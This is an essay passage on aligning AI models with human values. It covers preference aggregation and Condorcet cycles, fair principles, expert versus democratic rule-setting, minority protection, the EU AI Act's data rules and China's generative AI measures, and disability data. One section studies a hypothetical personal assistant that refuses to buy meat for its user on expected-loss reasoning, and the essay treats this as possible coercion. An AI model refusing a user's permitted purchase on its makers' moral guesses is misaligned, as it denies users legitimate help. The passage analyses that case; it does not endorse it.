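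People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral. A neutral answer might mean that two designs were equally good, that a picture could not show whether a square felt safe, or that the person rejected the question. The training could not distinguish these reasons. Mushkani therefore separates producing varied outputs from giving people a real say over categories, counting rules and later revisions, since a project can do the first without the second.

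Aggregation has difficulties that better questionnaires can't remove. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three ways for a chatbot to answer a question about abortion:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Refuse | Explain the main views | Give an opinion |
| Group 2 | Explain the main views | Give an opinion | Refuse |
| Group 3 | Give an opinion | Refuse | Explain the main views |

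Two groups out of three would rather the chatbot refuse than explain, two would rather it explain than give an opinion, and two would rather it give an opinion than refuse. Whatever the chatbot does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel points out that later "impossibility theorems", beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, show that every consistent rule for combining rankings breaks some mild condition of reasonableness. Scoring the options out of 100 avoids this cycle, but only by assuming that one person's 80 means the same as another's.

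Each of the three decisions also gives people a way to cheat. Baum's examples include giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions and drawing electoral districts in one's own favor. The most extreme example is killing everyone who disagrees. A system that follows the values of whoever is alive would then adopt the killer's values and could reward the killing.

Some of these distortions have already happened. Baum observes that genocide against Indigenous peoples has reduced the weight of their values in any count of the living. Attempts to eradicate te reo Māori similarly reduced its share of language data. A proportional sample of today's speech would reproduce that reduced share, and objecting to this requires a standard of fairness from outside the sample.

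### Fair principles instead of a mirror

Gabriel doubts that any population's existing opinions can supply that standard. People can be wrong about what they ought to do, so even a complete record of their choices would not show whether those choices were good. A developer who trains a model on human behaviour must also decide whose behaviour to include, which is a moral judgement.

Gabriel wants developers to look for *fair* principles, which people with different beliefs could accept for a specific purpose, rather than find the one true morality and program it in. No existing moral theory is convincing enough, and even a correct one would have to be forced on people who reasonably rejected it. Gabriel considers three ways to look for fair principles.

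The first is an *overlapping consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. One person may oppose torture because life is sacred and another because it causes suffering, but a chatbot that refuses to help a torturer satisfies both.

Widely supported human rights, such as rights against violence, give little guidance on how to answer most questions. Rights to healthcare or education give more guidance but are more disputed. Human rights law also developed mainly to regulate governments, so it does not translate directly into rules for a chatbot. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which Gabriel cites, found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed deeply over what those principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share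 of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) add in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* that critics accuse even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values. In their 2021 experiments, an early version of GPT-3 recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty when summarising it, but changed the values in UN and UNESCO documents less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording drafted by consensus resists such changes. The sample was small and the model is obsolete, and a faithful summary of a declaration does not show that the world agrees with it.

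Gabriel's second method is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs, wealth or place in society. In the two-country example, they would not know whether they lived in country A or B, or whether they could afford the chatbot. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems and some human control, and perhaps to insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. They would have little reason to count only users, since they might not be users themselves. But the veil is a thought experiment, so whoever conducts it has to guess what people would choose, and two philosophers could guess differently.

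The third is to combine people's views through *social choice*, including voting and public discussion. This method again faces the difficulties of standing and aggregation, but Gabriel thinks it has an advantage over the others because an actual vote can make a principle legitimate as well as defensible. The three methods could work together, with rights limiting the options and people voting on those that remain.

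### Experts, the public and coercion

If the task is to find good principles, perhaps specialists should do it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025; Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote about manipulation) compare this "epistocratic" approach, in which experts on moral and other norms choose a model's rules, with a democratic one, in which the people affected choose them. They stress that training techniques do not determine which approach to use. Philosophers could write a model's constitution, or the public could, as in Anthropic's experiment.

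One argument for reflecting the public is that it will choose better, because people usually know their own circumstances and large groups can be more accurate than their members. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

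Real voters read the same news and influence one another, so they are not independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, which is awkward for anyone who favours democracy because we cannot be sure that moral questions have one.

The other argument is that choosing rules for people without their consent wrongs them, even if the rules are good. Steingrüber and Baum think the best version of it concerns coercion, and that its supporters must establish four things:

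1. Developers can coerce people through a model's rules.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Expert judgement could not prevent or justify it.

Their test case is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily go to a shop or switch to another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, its makers have taken away a real freedom. So whether the first claim holds depends on the market as well as the model.

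The second claim requires people who are otherwise unsure about morality to hold at least one moral conviction, that coercion needs a justification. This is a tension but hardly a contradiction, because someone can be more confident about coercion than about whether eating meat is wrong.

The third is harder to establish. Any voting procedure rests on values such as equality, which some people affected may reject. A procedure that satisfies nearly everyone may also yield principles too weak to regulate anything, like some of the vaguer statements in Anthropic's exercise. Somebody else then has to interpret them, which could bring back the imposition the vote was supposed to avoid.

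Experts could answer the fourth claim by appealing to rules for acting under moral uncertainty. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that buying meat is harmless, in which case refusing means a loss of one unit from inconvenience, and a 40 per cent chance that buying it is a serious wrong, with a loss of ten units. Buying then has an expected loss of 4 (0.4 × 10), and refusing has an expected loss of 0.6 (0.6 × 1). Under a rule that minimises expected loss, the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think buying meat is probably harmless.

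Few meat-eaters would accept the result in this example, because they would dispute the 40 per cent and the ten. Gabriel argues more generally that people who use such methods must still convince others who assign different probabilities. Even a careful calculation by an expert can reflect only that expert's moral views.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough on its own and suggest combining them, with safeguards against AI monopolies. For example, experts could check whether a medical model's statements are true, while patients help decide how it should weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. The case for giving the public a say is strongest where people cannot practically avoid the system.

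### Many models or one that adjusts

If coercion depends on a lack of alternatives, a society could avoid much of it by having many models with different values. A religious user could choose one that draws on scripture, and a secular user could choose a different one. No one would have to calculate humanity's average opinion. A single adjustable model could offer the same choice.

Having several companies develop models does not guarantee that the models will differ in outlook, however. A user who switched between the models that Zhang and colleagues tested would often have found the same values. To give users a real choice, developers would have to make their models differ deliberately, or let other organisations adapt them.

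The ability to adjust a model also helps only the person who has it. A job applicant can't choose the employer's hiring software, and a pedestrian can't change the settings of an approaching car. Users shouldn't be able to remove every limit either, because some settings, such as one that permits fraud, would harm other people. Adjustable models therefore still need some shared rules, and the dispute over who should write them continues, but over fewer questions.

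### Minorities and unreasonable views

Any rule that follows the majority can leave the same people losing every time. If a group splits 60 to 40 on many questions, everyone can expect to win about 60 per cent of the time when the sides change at random, but 40 per cent never win when the sides stay the same. Miller argues that such a permanent majority destroys political equality even though everyone has a vote. Miller thinks democracy works best among people whose interests overlap and who feel enough solidarity to look for decisions that others can accept.

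The users of a global chatbot did not agree to govern themselves together, and most will never deal with one another, so little restrains a majority. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings may also settle thousands of questions at once, with no later elections in which the losing side can recover. Adding raters from a minority may change nothing, because the majority can still outvote them.

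Some protections for minorities, including the scoring rule in Anthropic's exercise, give a few people a veto over the majority, and a defender of majority rule could object to that. Rights restrict the majority less, because they remove only a few options, such as insulting a religious minority on request, and leave the majority free to choose among the rest. Letting people adjust answers that affect only themselves restricts the majority even less.

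Developers also have to decide whether to include every opinion. Gabriel asks whether a model's data should exclude the behaviour of people who are "manifestly unethical" or unreasonable. Including everything could teach a model to treat contempt for a minority as a respectable view. But a power to exclude unreasonable people is easy to abuse, and Baum's list of manipulations begins with giving standing only to allies.

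It helps to judge views rather than people. A conspiracy theorist who is wrong about vaccines can still say something useful about loneliness or rural transport. Evidence should override false factual beliefs, however popular they are. On moral questions, a reasonable test is whether a view allows others to live as equals. This rules out a demand to silence a faith, but not a strict faith. The test isn't neutral because it assumes that people are equal, but Gabriel's fair principles start from the same assumption. Unpopularity is a bad reason to exclude a view, because many moral reforms began as the opinion of a few.

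### What European and Chinese law require

Under European law, the population that data should represent depends on what a system is for. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, datasets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The datasets must also reflect the system's particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the purpose requires it.

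A provider of software that screens applicants for warehouse jobs in Portugal must therefore consider those applicants rather than all Europeans or the employers who buy the software. This resembles the all-affected principle, except that the applicants get consideration but no vote. The article does not say whether "sufficiently representative" means proportion or coverage. Its requirement to look for discriminatory bias favours coverage, since a proportional sample can include very few people from small groups.

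*Article 42* presumes that a system meets the requirement about setting if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. This makes compliance only a little easier, since the provider must show much the same thing with or without the presumption.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other safety laws. Even then, Article 10 will not specify whose opinions the maker of a general chatbot should follow.

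China regulates public chatbots more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to take effective measures to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data. The word translated here as "truth", *zhenshixing*, can also mean "authenticity", and some translations use that. Providers must also prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, region, sex, age and other traits, including when they select training data.

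The same rules require services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A provider could therefore gather diverse training data, with writing from every province and faith, and still have to keep some of the opinions in it out of the model's answers. Training on data that is "authentic" in this sense, meaning genuine or true, does not make the outputs reflect the range of Chinese opinion.

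The 2023 rules are still in force, although they are labelled "interim". Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the state news agency, treats them as part of the current framework. It also says that review of training content and outputs has become stricter for Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified, though it attributed this to rules on labelling AI content and new rules for particular sectors.

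The European and Chinese laws don't require a model to mirror a population's opinions, and neither does the American order on "woke AI". The European approach leaves much to providers, who define a model's purpose and so decide which population matters. The Chinese approach is clearer about whose values should prevail, but it gives people who disagree with the official values no standing to change them.

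### Where representative data may be unattainable

Even a clear purpose does not guarantee that suitable data can exist. Suppose a Portuguese employer's software must work for disabled applicants. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the disability and human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening explains why this is harder than adding another group to a dataset. Human rights law treats disability as the result of an impairment combined with barriers in the person's surroundings. A wheelchair user may face few difficulties in one office and be unable to enter another, so a medical label leaves out information the software needs.

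A population can also be too small to supply the data a developer wants. A condition that affects one person in 10,000 would affect 1,000 people in a country of 10 million. A proportional dataset of 100,000 people would include about ten of them. A developer who wanted 300 people of each sex in each of four age groups would need 2,400, more than twice as many as exist in the country. Data from abroad would add information about the impairment but would reflect different buildings, schools and laws. Dividing the groups further by a second disability or by language would make them smaller still.

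Taking part is also riskier for those few people. Removing names gives little protection to someone with a rare condition, since their age and town may be enough to identify them. Duell-Piening notes that rare information may also be easier to extract from a trained model. Many people have good reasons to hide a disability, particularly from employers. Requiring everyone to disclose it would improve the dataset but take away a choice that human rights law protects.

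The amended AI Act addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The article extends the permission to other AI systems and models under the same conditions, but does not require their makers to look for bias.

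These safeguards reduce the danger of misuse, but they cannot supply data when too few people have a condition or when people would rather not disclose it. Duell-Piening asks why the law should permit such intrusion when there is little evidence that disability data corrects bias. The objection goes too far for common impairments, where a modest number of willing testers could reveal that a video interview tool penalises people who stammer. It is much stronger for rare conditions and unusual combinations of conditions.

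No dataset will ever represent an applicant with a condition that nobody else in the country shares, but three other approaches could help them. Developers can let people state what they need instead of inferring it from a category. Duell-Piening attributes this approach to a researcher named Wald, who recommends personalisation over classification. An employer can offer every applicant an interview with a person, without asking why they want one. Disabled people can help decide whether to use the software at all, as their movement's principle "Nothing about us, without us" requires.
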